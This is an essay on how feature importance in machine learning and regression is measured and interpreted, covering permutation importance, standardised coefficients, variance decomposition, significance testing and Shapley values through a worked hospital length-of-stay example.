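| Measure | Age | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average prediction at each value | 16 | 16 |
| Total index, values from any patient | 16 | 0 |
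| Total index, values from similar patients | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 32 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0 | 0 |

The measures in the second and fourth rows change one column at a time and use values from any patient. Changing the year of birth doesn't change the predictions, so it scores zero, while age keeps its old score. Under conditional permutation, age scores zero too. All patients born in 1976 are 50, so the only plausible replacement for a 50-year-old's age is 50, and the prediction never changes. Retraining without age doesn't reduce accuracy either, because the new model can give year of birth a coefficient of −0.2 and make the same predictions as before.

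The measure in the first row is a version of the Sobol index that some analysts use for correlated features. It groups real patients by the value of a feature, averages the predictions in each group, and takes the variance of these averages. Patients born in 1946 have long predicted stays, so year of birth gets the same 16 as age even though the formula doesn't use it. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that variance-based methods need extra care when features are dependent. The function can then have more than one split into parts, and the parts can be correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the total.

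Each zero in the last row holds only if the other column stays. If the hospital deletes both columns, the loss rises by 16. Hooker and Mentch consider removing or shuffling pairs of features together to be the most reliable check for this kind of compensation, and Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend interpreting dependent features jointly. They mention a study in which researchers predicted people's personalities from 1,821 features of their smartphone use and scored the features in groups, such as everything to do with apps. Grouping works well if the groups mean something to the reader, and with so many features it may be the only practical option.

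Permutation importance has a further problem with duplicates, which is that the scores depend on how the model happens to divide the work between them. Any model that gives age a coefficient of a and year of birth a coefficient of a − 0.2 makes exactly the same predictions for real patients, if we adjust the constant. But the permutation importance of age is 800a²:

| Coefficient of age | Coefficient of year of birth | Importance of age | Importance of year of birth |
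|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 128 | 32 |

An even split between age and year of birth makes age look a quarter as important as before, and year of birth doesn't make up the difference. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large coefficients, would choose this even split. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes a related point about correlated features, using several linear models that all give a feature a coefficient of 0.5 but may rely on it to different degrees.

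*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* responds to this by replacing the single score with a range. It considers every model in a chosen class that predicts nearly as well as a reference model, and reports the lowest and highest permutation importance among them. It calls this range model class reliance. If the lowest value is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, and if the highest is low, none of them does. For age and year of birth, the range among linear models runs from no reliance to arbitrarily high reliance. This is accurate but not very helpful, and limiting the size of the coefficients would narrow the range.

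The paper applies this to COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The researchers couldn't run COMPAS, so they studied flexible models that reproduced its scores relatively well on records from Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relied on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS, which nobody outside the company could check directly.

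### Patients who could not exist

When features are correlated, shuffling one of them creates cases that never occur, as partial dependence also does. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If pregnancy is shuffled among the patients, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women, so the importance score depends partly on how the model extrapolates beyond its data.

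To find out how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a linear function of ten features, each evenly spread between 0 and 1, with coefficients between 0 and 1.5. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, so they should have tied in importance. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above x₉, whose coefficient was 1.2. The linear models still ranked them correctly.

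A smaller experiment shows why. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no influence, but the two features again had a correlation of 0.9. The data therefore lay along a diagonal, with almost no cases that combined a high x₁ with a low x₂. A decision tree fills that empty corner by extending a neighbouring group, which in some trees has high values of both features and in others low values of both. Shuffling x₂ can move a case with two high values into the empty corner. Some of the trees then predict a low outcome for it, which lowers the forest's average and makes x₂ look important. Outside the data, the neural networks' predictions varied a lot from one trained network to the next, which also raised the importance scores.

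So the problem arises only when features are correlated and the model is flexible. In another simulation, enough training data eliminated the exaggeration when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. Hooker and Mentch also compared two scores on hourly bike rentals, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation, but quite low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest before measuring the loss. Extrapolation may not fully explain that gap, since retraining also lets other features, such as the season, stand in for temperature.

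The paper recommends retraining or conditional permutation as alternatives. Retraining is slow with many features, and conditional permutation requires a separate model of which values are plausible given the rest of the record.

Borgonovo and colleagues offer a recipe for that second problem:

1. Convert each feature to ranks, and then to the values that those ranks would have in a normal distribution.
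2. Predict the converted feature from the other converted features.
3. Shuffle only the residuals, meaning the differences between the actual and the predicted values.
4. Add the shuffled residuals back to the predictions and convert the results to the feature's original scale.

Shuffling residuals is an older idea, but without the conversion it can create points outside the data. In their example of two evenly spread features with a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside the possible range until they added the first and last steps. They prove that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features has a form called a Gaussian copula. This excludes dependence that changes direction. For example, if infants and the very old needed a lot of nursing care and everyone else needed little, knowing the amount of care would narrow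 down a patient's age, but the method could miss this relationship.

Impossible cases may not always be a problem. Scholbeck and colleagues mention the view that an extrapolated prediction is still an accurate record of what the model does, but they doubt that explaining a model is very useful where it no longer reflects anything real. Molnar and colleagues, however, say that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is outside its data. That seems right for testing software. If a clerk might enter an age from the wrong patient's file, the hospital should want to know what the model would do with it.

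Switching from ordinary to conditional permutation to avoid impossible cases such as pregnant men also changes what is measured, from how much the model uses a feature to how much the feature adds to the others. Molnar and colleagues note in their list of pitfalls that two highly dependent features can both be important under ordinary permutation and both have very low conditional importance. In the year-of-birth example, the hospital model computes every prediction from age, yet conditional permutation gives age a score of zero.

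### Does importance need true outcomes?

Casalicchio and colleagues use the word "importance" only for scores that measure a feature's contribution to predictive performance and therefore require the true outcomes. They acknowledge in a footnote that others also use it for methods that need only predictions, which they would class as feature effects. By this rule, the permutation importance of 32 is an importance, but the variance contribution of 16 is not.

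Their reason comes from biomedical research. When researchers add a new marker to a model, they want to know both how it affects the predictions and whether it improves them. A marker can change the predictions a lot without making them any better, and having a word for each makes it harder to present one as the other. SLDS LMU's *Introduction to loss-based feature importance*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, follows the same usage but notes that variance-based notions of importance exist.

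In sensitivity analysis, analysts have measured importance from a model's outputs alone for decades. Borgonovo and colleagues describe total indices as feature importance measures that come from the literature on simulation, which helps explain the reliance on outputs. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that models in this field are often built from known processes instead of being trained on examples, as in hydrology or climate research. An analyst who wants to know which inputs drive a forecast of the climate in 2080 has no true outcomes to compare it with. The answer still helps the analyst decide which inputs to measure more precisely and which to hold fixed. A definition of importance that required true outcomes would exclude much of what the field studies.

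For squared loss, we can see exactly what the two sides disagree about. Write f for the original prediction and f′ for the prediction after shuffling. The rise in loss is then

average of (f − f′)² + 2 × average of (y − f)(f − f′)

The first term is twice the total index and uses only predictions. The second term requires the true outcomes and depends on whether the model's errors are related to the feature. For age and the complication, the second term is zero. For the code, the first term is 2 and the second is −2. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that permutation importance is exactly twice the total index if the model predicts perfectly, because y − f is then always zero. The hospital example shows that the same rule holds for an imperfect model when its errors are unrelated to the feature, as they are for age and the complication. Apart from the factor of two, the choice of definition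 therefore makes little difference for a well-fitted model but a large difference for an overfitted one.

Molnar and colleagues show how much two kinds of importance score can differ. They trained boosted trees on a small data set with 20 features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. On new data, the permutation importance of every feature was about zero. An importance score based on Shapley values, which is computed only from the predictions, was clearly above zero for the features that the model had used. Both results are correct, and Molnar and colleagues count both scores as importance, which they define as a feature's contribution to either the model's performance or the variance of its predictions. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl all co-wrote the paper, so they seem to have relaxed their use of the word within two years.

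I think they were right to relax it. Calling everything else an effect creates a new confusion, because a variance contribution of 16 lacks what makes an effect useful. It has no direction and doesn't refer to any particular change in age. It is better to use "importance" for both and always say which kind.

The Munich slides also suggest a more detailed division than the one between predictions and outcomes. They separate whether changing a feature changes the prediction, whether the feature contains information about the outcome, and whether the model needs the feature to predict as well as it does. With year of birth in the data, the hospital's features come out as follows:

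| Feature | Does changing it change the prediction? | Does it contain information about the stay? | Does the model need it to predict as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | yes | yes | yes |
| Age | yes | yes | no |
| Code | yes | no | no |
| Year of birth | no | yes | no |

Casalicchio and colleagues' stricter usage guards against the error of reading the code's variance contribution of 1 as evidence that the code helps to predict anything. But the hospital could just as easily make the opposite error and conclude from the code's permutation importance of 0 that the code is harmless, even though a patient whose code is 2 gets a predicted stay four days longer than an otherwise identical patient whose code is −2.

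## Regression coefficients read as effects and as importance

Social scientists were ranking features by their regression coefficients long before permutation importance existed. In a linear regression, a feature's coefficient is the change in the prediction for one more unit of that feature when the other features stay the same, so it is a feature effect. But people who fit a regression usually want to know which feature matters most, and the coefficients are the first numbers they see. In the hospital model, the coefficients are 10 for the complication, 1 for the code and 0.2 for age, which makes age look like the least important of the three.

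That ranking depends on the units. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) gives the example of height, whose coefficient is a hundred times larger in metres than in centimetres. If the hospital recorded age in centuries, the coefficient for age would be 20, twice that of the complication, but the predictions would not change.

Changing the units helps only if it is clear what the ranking is meant to show. In *Concepts of relative importance*, Kruskal (1984) found competing ways to interpret relative importance when an outcome depends on several causes and on chance.

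### Achen's three kinds of importance

The political scientist Christopher Achen had already separated three meanings in a 1982 book on interpreting regression. Grömping summarises them as theoretical importance, level importance and dispersion importance. All three start from the same coefficient:

| Feature | Theoretical (coefficient) | Level (coefficient × mean) | Dispersion (coefficient × standard deviation) |
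|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | 10 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| Code | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Theoretical importance is how strongly the outcome responds to the feature, regardless of which patients are in the hospital. Achen measures it with the raw coefficient, which is the feature effect, provided that the feature has a natural scale. This works for the complication, which a patient either has or doesn't have, but there is no natural number of years to compare with one complication.

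Level importance is the feature's contribution to the average outcome, given the feature's current average. The three values in that column and the constant of 2 add up to 12.1 days, the average prediction. The complication has a level importance of 0.1 days because eliminating it would lower the average prediction by that amount. The 10 days for age come from comparing the present patients with a hospital full of newborns, which is a less useful comparison.

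Level importance therefore needs a variable with a meaningful zero. Suppose the hospital replaced age in the formula with year of birth. The coefficient would be −0.2 and the average year 1976, giving a level importance of −395.2 days. The constant would rise to 407.2, so the predictions would stay the same.

Dispersion importance is about how much the feature contributes to the differences between patients. Achen's measure here is the standardised coefficient, also called a beta weight:

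standardised coefficient = coefficient × (standard deviation of the feature) / (standard deviation of the outcome)

The table leaves out the last division because it is the same for every feature and can't change the order. Squaring the values in that column gives 0.99, 16 and 1, the variance contributions from before. Achen criticised how widely people used this measure and thought the question it answers was not usually of interest.

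Age ranks last by theoretical importance and first by the other two measures. Someone who reports only that age is "the most important predictor" hasn't said which kind of importance they mean. Grömping mentions a team of researchers who seem to have rediscovered level importance and who preferred it to dividing up the variance because it was simpler. She finds this a strange reason, since the choice should depend on the research question.

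### King's case against standardised coefficients

The best-known attack on standardised coefficients is by the political scientist Gary King. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, invents a regression that predicts how often people visit the doctor each year:

visits = 10 − 1.5 × apples per week − 0.25 × oranges per week + 2 × perception

Perception is how beneficial a person thinks doctors are, on a scale from 1 to 10.

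His first premise is that two coefficients are comparable only if the features share a meaningful unit. Apples and oranges can be compared by the piece or by the dollar. For someone who can eat one more piece of fruit, the apple is the better choice, because it prevents 1.5 visits and an orange prevents 0.25. If apples cost 50 cents and oranges 5 cents, oranges are the better choice for someone with a dollar to spend, because twenty oranges prevent 5 visits and two apples prevent 3. Apples and perceptions share no meaningful unit, so comparing their coefficients of 1.5 and 2 is meaningless.

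The second premise is that standardising can't supply the missing unit. It only rescales the numbers, so it can't create a basis for comparison where there was none. King quotes Achen: "To replace the unmeasurable by the unmeaningful is not progress." The standardised coefficient is also hard to interpret, because it describes the effect of eating one more standard deviation of apples.

King considers his third premise the most serious. A standardised coefficient measures both the relationship between the feature and the outcome and the spread of the feature, and a reader can't separate them. He shows this with three data points, (2, 5), (4, 5) and (4, 6), which give a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. He then adds a fourth point on the same line, (20, 9.5). The slope is still 0.25, but the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98 because x now varies much more.

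The problem is especially bad for yes-or-no features, because their standard deviation depends on how common a "yes" is. In the hospital example, the complication adds ten days for anyone who has it, and its dispersion importance is about 1 because one patient in 100 has it. If one in five had it, the value would be 4, the same as for age, although the complication would still add ten days.

King objects to R², the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains, for the same reason. He describes two plots by Achen in which the points fit the line equally closely but the spread of x differs. R² is 0.2 in one plot and 0.5 in the other.

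He concludes that researchers should report raw coefficients and mostly stop asking which variable is most important. It is usually enough to know that a feature still seems to have an important influence on the outcome after controlling for the others. He allows some exceptions. A researcher might standardise a single control variable that is hard to interpret, and a standard deviation may be the most natural unit for some psychological scales. But he wants researchers to justify standardisation separately for each variable.

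The first premise is hard to dispute if the question is about effects. The second and third don't fit together so well. The raw coefficient contains no information about how widely a feature varies among patients, so standardising can't both bring in that spread and add nothing. King seems to object mainly because the spread is irrelevant to what political scientists want to know. He says they typically want the relationship alone, or at least the relationship and the spread separately. That's a good reason to report both numbers, but it doesn't show that nobody should ever multiply them.

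### Comparing features within one population

The product is the right number for some questions, such as why some patients' predicted stays are longer than others'. Age explains less of those differences at the children's hospital because the children's ages are so similar, and its dispersion importance there is 0.8 instead of 4.

Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, recommend standardised coefficients for an initial ranking of features by importance. These coefficients put all the features on one scale, and most statistical software computes them. When the features are uncorrelated, they are sufficient, because each coefficient equals the feature's correlation with the outcome and the squared coefficients add up to R².

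When features are correlated, the ranking becomes less reliable. One feature's standardised coefficient may include most of the variance that several features explain jointly, which makes the others' coefficients too small. A feature can even have a large coefficient when it is unrelated to the outcome by itself. Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay from the pain patients report, and some patients complain more than others about the same pain. Scores on a questionnaire about complaining might be unrelated to length of stay, but the regression could use them to correct the pain reports and so give them a substantial coefficient. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Nathans and colleagues therefore advise adding at least one other measure when features are correlated, and always naming the measure, since "variable importance" has no meaning without one.

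Economists rely on standardised coefficients too. *Beyond the Stars* (Sterck, 2016) quotes several papers that use them to argue that an effect is economically important. In one, a standard deviation of genetic distance between populations accounts for 16.79% of a standard deviation of income differences. When Sterck asked economists what "economic importance" meant, a large majority chose a variable's contribution to deviations in the level of the outcome, which is close to Achen's dispersion importance.

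Sterck thinks standardised coefficients are a reasonable way to compare two variables in the same regression, but a poor way to judge how much one variable matters in absolute terms. The coefficients don't add up to any fixed total. If actual hospital stays had a standard deviation of 5 days, the standardised coefficients would be about 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, adding up to 1.2. Age, with the coefficient of 0.8, would account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance between patients, but a reader could easily take the coefficient to mean 80%. Sterck proposes rescaling the coefficients so that the contributions of the variables and the unexplained remainder add up to 100%. When he applied this to the long-run causes of economic development, no single factor explained more than 11% of the deviations in log income per person.

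One of the papers that he quotes also compares its standardised coefficient, of 0.20 to 0.30, with those from earlier work on a different subject. King's third premise applies fully here, because the variables may have had different spreads in each data set. Similar standardised coefficients could therefore correspond to very different effects, and very different coefficients to similar effects.

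### Dividing the explained variance

With independent features, the explained variance has an obvious division. With correlated features it doesn't, and Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, shows why. For two features with coefficients b₁ and b₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation ρ, the explained variance is

b₁²v₁ + b₂²v₂ + 2b₁b₂√(v₁v₂)ρ

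The first two terms each belong to one feature. The last term exists only because the features are correlated, and the formula does not assign it to either one.

Suppose the hospital model has only two features. Age adds 0.2 days per year, as before, and a frailty score with a standard deviation of 1 adds 2 days per point. Older patients tend to be frailer, with a correlation of 0.5. The explained variance is then 16 + 4 + 8 = 28. The 8 comes from the correlation between age and frailty, so it is unclear how much of it to attribute to each.

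A common approach is to add the features to the regression one at a time and measure how much each improves it. If age goes first, it explains 25, because it is credited with the whole shared term and also stands in for part of frailty's own contribution. Frailty then adds only 3. If frailty goes first, it explains 16 and age adds 12, so changing the order alone makes frailty the more important feature.

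Two methods average over every order in which the features can enter the regression, so that nobody has to choose one. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed the first in 1980, and it gives every order the same weight. Other researchers have since reinvented it several times, once using the Shapley value from game theory. Feldman proposed the second in 2005, and it gives more weight to orders in which the strong predictors come early. An older method, proposed by Hoffman, multiplies each standardised coefficient by the feature's correlation with the outcome. With two features, this splits the shared term equally between them.

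| Method | Age | Frailty |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 25 | 3 |
| Frailty first | 12 | 16 |
| Equal average over orders | 18.5 | 9.5 |
| Weighted average over orders | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Half of the shared term each | 20 | 8 |

Every row adds up to 28. Grömping rejects the last method because its shares can be negative. If the correlation were −0.8 instead of 0.5, frailty would get −2.4 out of a total of 7.2, and a negative share is hard to interpret.

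Choosing between the two averages is harder, and the disagreement is about features with a coefficient of zero. Feldman regarded such features as spurious and designed his weights so that these features always receive none of the explained variance, whereas the equal average can give them some. Suppose age had a coefficient of 0 in the example, while frailty kept its coefficient of 2. The explained variance would be 4. The equal average would assign 0.5 of it to age, and the weighted average would assign none.

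Grömping argues that whether a feature with a coefficient of zero should also get a zero share of importance depends on what causes what, which the regression can't reveal. If ageing makes patients frail and frailty keeps them in hospital, then age does lengthen stays, even though its coefficient is zero once frailty is in the model. A share of zero would be wrong for someone choosing where to intervene. If the feature is instead the use of a walking stick, zero seems right, because frail patients use sticks but sticks don't keep anyone in hospital. The regression could be identical in both cases. For pure prediction, she accepts that a feature with a coefficient of zero adds nothing useful as long as the other features are available.

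*The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) turns this into a rule to use the equal average for explanation and the weighted average for prediction. The rule is convenient but probably too simple. The equal average gives a share to a walking stick just as it does to age, so it doesn't explain anything unless one already has some idea of the causes.

Grömping writes that there is still no convincing theoretical basis for any of these importance measures, but that some are useful for a crude assessment when nobody has a good theory of the subject. Researchers who can work with a detailed causal model should use that instead. Importance measures are therefore suited to an early stage of research, for example when a hospital has thirty candidate features and can study only a few of them closely.

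### Statistical significance

Many researchers have skipped all of these measures and ranked features by statistical significance. In 1989, Kruskal and Majors reported on a sample of recent papers with "relative importance" or an equivalent phrase in their titles. One-fifth of the papers used statistical significance as the measure. Grömping lists chemistry, banking, genetics, law and history among the fields the papers came from. Research of this kind covered topics such as the roles of family environment and heredity in obesity. Kruskal and Majors found that researchers were keen to make statements about relative importance but showed little interest in what the statements meant, or in trying more than one measure.

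A significance test uses the t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary from sample to sample. If the true coefficient were zero, chance would rarely produce a t-value far from zero. By convention, a coefficient is significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2.

Suppose the hospital had fitted its model to 100 patients, one of whom had the complication, and the unpredictable part of the stay had a standard deviation of 10 days. The standard errors would be roughly 10 for the complication, 0.05 for age and 1 for the code, giving t-values of 1, 4 and 1. The complication adds ten days to the stay, but it has the same t-value as a meaningless code because a single patient provides very little evidence. With 10,000 patients, 100 of them with the complication, its t-value would be about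 10, although its effect would still be ten days.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million patients, a feature that lengthened the stay by 43 minutes per standard deviation would have a t-value of 3. The effect would be clearly statistically significant but too small to matter for planning beds.

The t-values of 1, 4 and 1 match the numbers in the dispersion column, which is only partly a coincidence. Grömping notes that ranking the features of one regression by their t-values gives the same order as ranking them by how much R² falls when each is removed. Some statisticians have defended that ranking for prediction. So the order of the t-values within one model contains some information about importance, but their size doesn't, because it grows with the number of patients. Labelling each feature only "significant" or "not significant" discards the order too.

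How often this misleads people depends on the field and the period. Sterck cites two reviews of the *American Economic Review* by McCloskey and Ziliak, who found that 70% of articles from the 1980s failed to distinguish statistical from economic significance and that 82% of papers from the 1990s confused the two. He adds that other economists dispute their view and that practice has changed considerably since. Alsmadi and Al-Hajj, in *The Magical Influence of Statistical Significance*, examined 1,122 tests in 55 master's theses from Mu'tah University. Of the statistically significant results, about 74% had little practical significance and only 10% had a lot.

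Coleman suggests reporting each feature's share of R² alongside its significance, or in place of it. That replaces a measure of evidence with a measure of importance, but he admits that the analyst still has to choose a cut-off. The analyst also has to choose how to divide the variance. In the example with age and frailty, frailty's share of the explained variance is 34% with the equal average and 20% with the weighted one, so a cut-off of 25% would keep frailty under the first method and drop it under the second.

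## Explaining a single prediction

The hospital model predicts a stay of 22 days for a 50-year-old patient with the complication and a code of 0. A ranking of features across all patients doesn't explain this prediction well. The complication comes last in some of those rankings, because it is rare, but it is the obvious reason why this patient's stay is long. A score for a single case can mean at least three things:

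| Feature | Sensitivity | Contribution | Contextual importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | 10 days, from no to yes | 9.9 days | 0.33 |
| Age | 0.2 days per year | 0 days | 0.53 |
| Code | 1 day per unit | 0 days | 0.13 |

Sensitivity is the slope of the model at this case, in days per unit of the feature. The complication is either present or absent, so it has no slope, and the table shows the full difference between the two predictions. A contribution is the part of a gap that a method assigns to the feature. The gap is between this prediction and a reference prediction, which here is the average of 12.1 days. The complication accounts for the whole gap of 9.9 days. Age contributes nothing because the patient is of exactly average age, although another year would still add 0.2 days.

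Contextual importance is the range of predictions a feature can produce for this patient, divided by the range all the features can produce together. If only age varied, from 10 to 90, the prediction would run from 14 to 30 days. If everything varied, it would run from 2 to 32 days, so the contextual importance of age is 16/30, or 0.53.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) to show how the first two scores differ. When both features are 0, the output is 1. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the output is more sensitive to x₁. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so x₂ contributes the whole output. Contextual importance is 0.5 for both features if each can go through a full cycle, because each term then ranges from −1 to 1.

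The contributions of 0 and 1 come from comparing each term with zero. If we instead compared each term with its value at an input of zero, both contributions would be 0, because the input in this case is already zero. A contribution therefore means little unless the reader knows what the term was compared with.

### Slopes and contributions

A common way to turn a slope into a contribution is to multiply it by the feature's value. For the hospital patient, this gives 10 × 1 = 10 days for the complication, 0.2 × 50 = 10 days for age and 0 for the code. These add up to 20, the difference between the prediction of 22 and the model's constant of 2. Age now contributes as much as the complication because the reference has changed from the average patient to a newborn without the complication.

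Multiplying the slope by the value can go wrong when the function is curved. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 the slope is only about 0.03, and multiplying it by x leaves it at 0.03. But going from 0 to 1 raised the output by 0.99. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other differentiable models, avoids this by averaging the slope along the way from the reference to the case:

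contribution = (value − reference value) × average slope along the straight line between them

Here it gives 0.99. The slope of 0.03 is still the right answer for someone who wants to know how a small increase in x from its current value would change the prediction.

With real models, a method may also compute the quantity it is meant to measure badly. To test this, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a neural network on 450,000 images of circular and square frames to identify which shape covered more area. It was right for just over 99% of new images. They knew what each pixel should contribute compared with a blank image, because a pixel in a square counts for the squares and a pixel in a circle counts against them. Some of the methods could not separate positive from negative contributions, and some always gave zero to a pixel whose value was zero. In a deeper network that counted atmospheric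 rivers (long bands of water vapour) in climate simulations, the slopes were too noisy to interpret. Mamalakis and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere and recommend comparing several. Comparing methods helps with noise, but a method that measures sensitivity need not agree with one that measures contribution.

### The Shapley value

Contributions are easy to find when a model adds up separate terms. When features interact, someone has to decide how to divide their joint effect. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, does this by averaging over orders. Statisticians use the same averaging to divide the explained variance of a regression, but here it divides a single prediction:

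1. Start from the average prediction, which is 12.1 days.
2. Put the features in some order, such as age, code, complication.
3. Reveal the first feature. Set it to this patient's value in every record, leave the other features as they are, and average the predictions. The change in the average is what the feature adds in this order.
4. Reveal the remaining features one by one in the same way, until the average equals the patient's own prediction of 22.
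5. Repeat this for every possible order, and average what each feature adds.

In the order above, the averages are 12.1, 12.1, 12.1 and 22. If the complication comes first, they are 12.1, 22, 22 and 22. The complication adds 9.9 days in all six orders, so its Shapley value is 9.9, and the other two features get 0.

In any model that adds up its terms, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. The 70-year-old from earlier, who has the complication and a code of −1, gets 9.9 days for the complication, 4 for age and −1 for the code. Adding these to 12.1 gives the prediction of 25 days.

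The order matters when features interact. Suppose two drugs lengthen a hospital stay by one day, but only if the patient takes both. If we compare the patient with someone who takes neither, the drug we reveal first adds nothing and the second adds a day, so averaging over both orders gives each drug half a day. If we compare the patient with someone who already takes one of the drugs, the other gets the whole day. Sarpong and Commey use the same function, x₁x₂, to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong.

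In general, with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions:

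- The contributions add up to the whole gap.
- Two features that always add the same amount get the same contribution.
- A feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- If one game is the sum of two others, so are its contributions.

A similar 2017 theorem by Lundberg and Lee is a large part of the appeal of SHAP, their software for estimating Shapley values. But Sarpong and Commey point out that the theorem takes v as given, so users still have to choose it. Exact calculation also requires computing v for 2^d sets of features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible for more than 20 features, so most software uses sampling instead.

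They also list misreadings from published papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's Shapley value. On this reading, another year of age would not change the 50-year-old's prediction.

### Främling's argument

Främling argues that Shapley values don't measure importance at all. His argument for linear models goes as follows:

1. The importance of a feature in a linear model is its weight (its coefficient).
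2. The weight is the same for every case and needs no reference value.
3. The Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so it depends on both the case and a reference.
4. The Shapley value is therefore something other than importance, which he calls influence.

His example is a student's average grade. A course's importance is its weight, which is its number of credits. The student's grades show how well each course went. A course's influence can be calculated only against a reference, such as the average grades of the other students.

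Most models aren't linear, so they have no single weight per feature. Främling replaces the weight with contextual importance, and adds a second score called contextual utility:

importance = (highest − lowest prediction when this feature varies) / (highest − lowest when all vary)

utility = (this prediction − lowest) / (highest − lowest), when only this feature varies

The importance is the height of the patient's ICE curve as a share of the model's full range, and the utility is the patient's position between the curve's lowest and highest points. The utility is 1 for the complication, since having it gives the longest possible stay, and 0.5 for age and the code. This counts a long stay as high utility, so a hospital that wanted short stays would reverse the scale. Someone who was refused a loan could look for features with high importance and low utility, where a better value would help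 most.

### Is importance the weight?

The third premise is true of linear models, but the first holds only under a condition that is easy to miss in the grade example. Age has the smallest weight in the hospital model, but the ranking of weights depends on the features' units, as with any regression coefficients. Främling's own definition of importance is how much changing a feature can change the output, and by that definition age would rank first over the ranges in the table.

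The weight and the definition agree in the grade example because every grade runs from 0 to 1. Patil and Främling (2023) state this condition explicitly in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* If we rescale the hospital's features to run from 0 to 1 as well, with age 10 as 0 and age 90 as 1, the weights become 10 for the complication, 16 for age and 4 for the code. Each weight then equals the range of the output as that feature varies, so dividing the weights by their sum of 30 gives the contextual importances.

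This weakens the second premise too, because contextual importance needs a range of values, though not an average patient, and the choice of range can decide the ranking. If the age range is 30 to 70 instead of 10 to 90, the importance of age falls to 8/22, or 0.36, and that of the complication rises from 0.33 to 0.45. If nobody has defined a range, Främling takes the smallest and largest values from the training data, so one 105-year-old patient could make age more important for everyone. The range also ignores how common the values are. With ages 10 to 90, the importance of the complication would be 0.33 even if only one patient in a million had it.

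A weaker version of the conclusion holds. A Shapley value depends on how unusual the patient's value for the feature is, so a contribution of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. But importance also depends on the choice of reference.

Främling also defines contextual influence as the importance multiplied by the difference between the utility and a fixed reference, usually 0.5. He considers this reference easier to understand than a population average, because it always means "averagely good". For a patient without the complication, the contextual influence is 0.33 × (0 − 0.5), or about −5 days on the model's 30-day range. The Shapley value is −0.1 days. Since 99 in 100 patients don't have the complication, the Shapley value seems to describe better how its absence makes this patient different.

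### What the experiments found

Främling's first experiment used the function 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄, with every feature between 0 and 1. For a case with all four features at 0.5, contextual importance returned the weights exactly. The estimated Shapley values averaged between −0.001 and 0.004 over 50 runs, and their signs changed at random from run to run. He calls the charts misleading, and they are, but the sign changes came from the software's sampling. The exact Shapley values are zero, which is correct because this case does not differ from the average.

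He chose average cases because they show the difference between importance and influence most clearly. The experiments therefore illustrate his distinction but can't show which score is better. Contextual importance was also much faster to compute. For the linear function, averaging it over 1,000 cases, 50 times, took 713 seconds, compared with 27,786 seconds for Shapley values.

One test on real data used a random forest to predict who survived the *Titanic*. It gave an eight-year-old boy a 63.6% chance of survival. Age had a contextual importance of 0.64 for him, compared with an average of 0.23 across passengers, so the score reflects what is special about a case. His sex had an importance of 0.33 and a utility of 0, meaning that being male was the worst possible value for his predicted chance of survival. The importances of his seven features add up to almost 2, so when features interact,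 one can't read their importances as shares of a whole.

The paper's text does not always match its results. According to the text, all the methods agreed on the order of importance across *Titanic* passengers, but in the reported numbers ticket class ranks first under contextual importance and sex ranks first under the others. For a person in a data set on incomes, capital gains is the most important feature according to the text, but its value in the table is 0.24, while marital status has 0.52.

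### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, start from the same formula for linear models as Främling. Unlike Främling, they think it fits the common intuition that a large coefficient signals importance if the features are suitably scaled. Their objections to Shapley values are mainly about correlated features, interactions and how people use the results.

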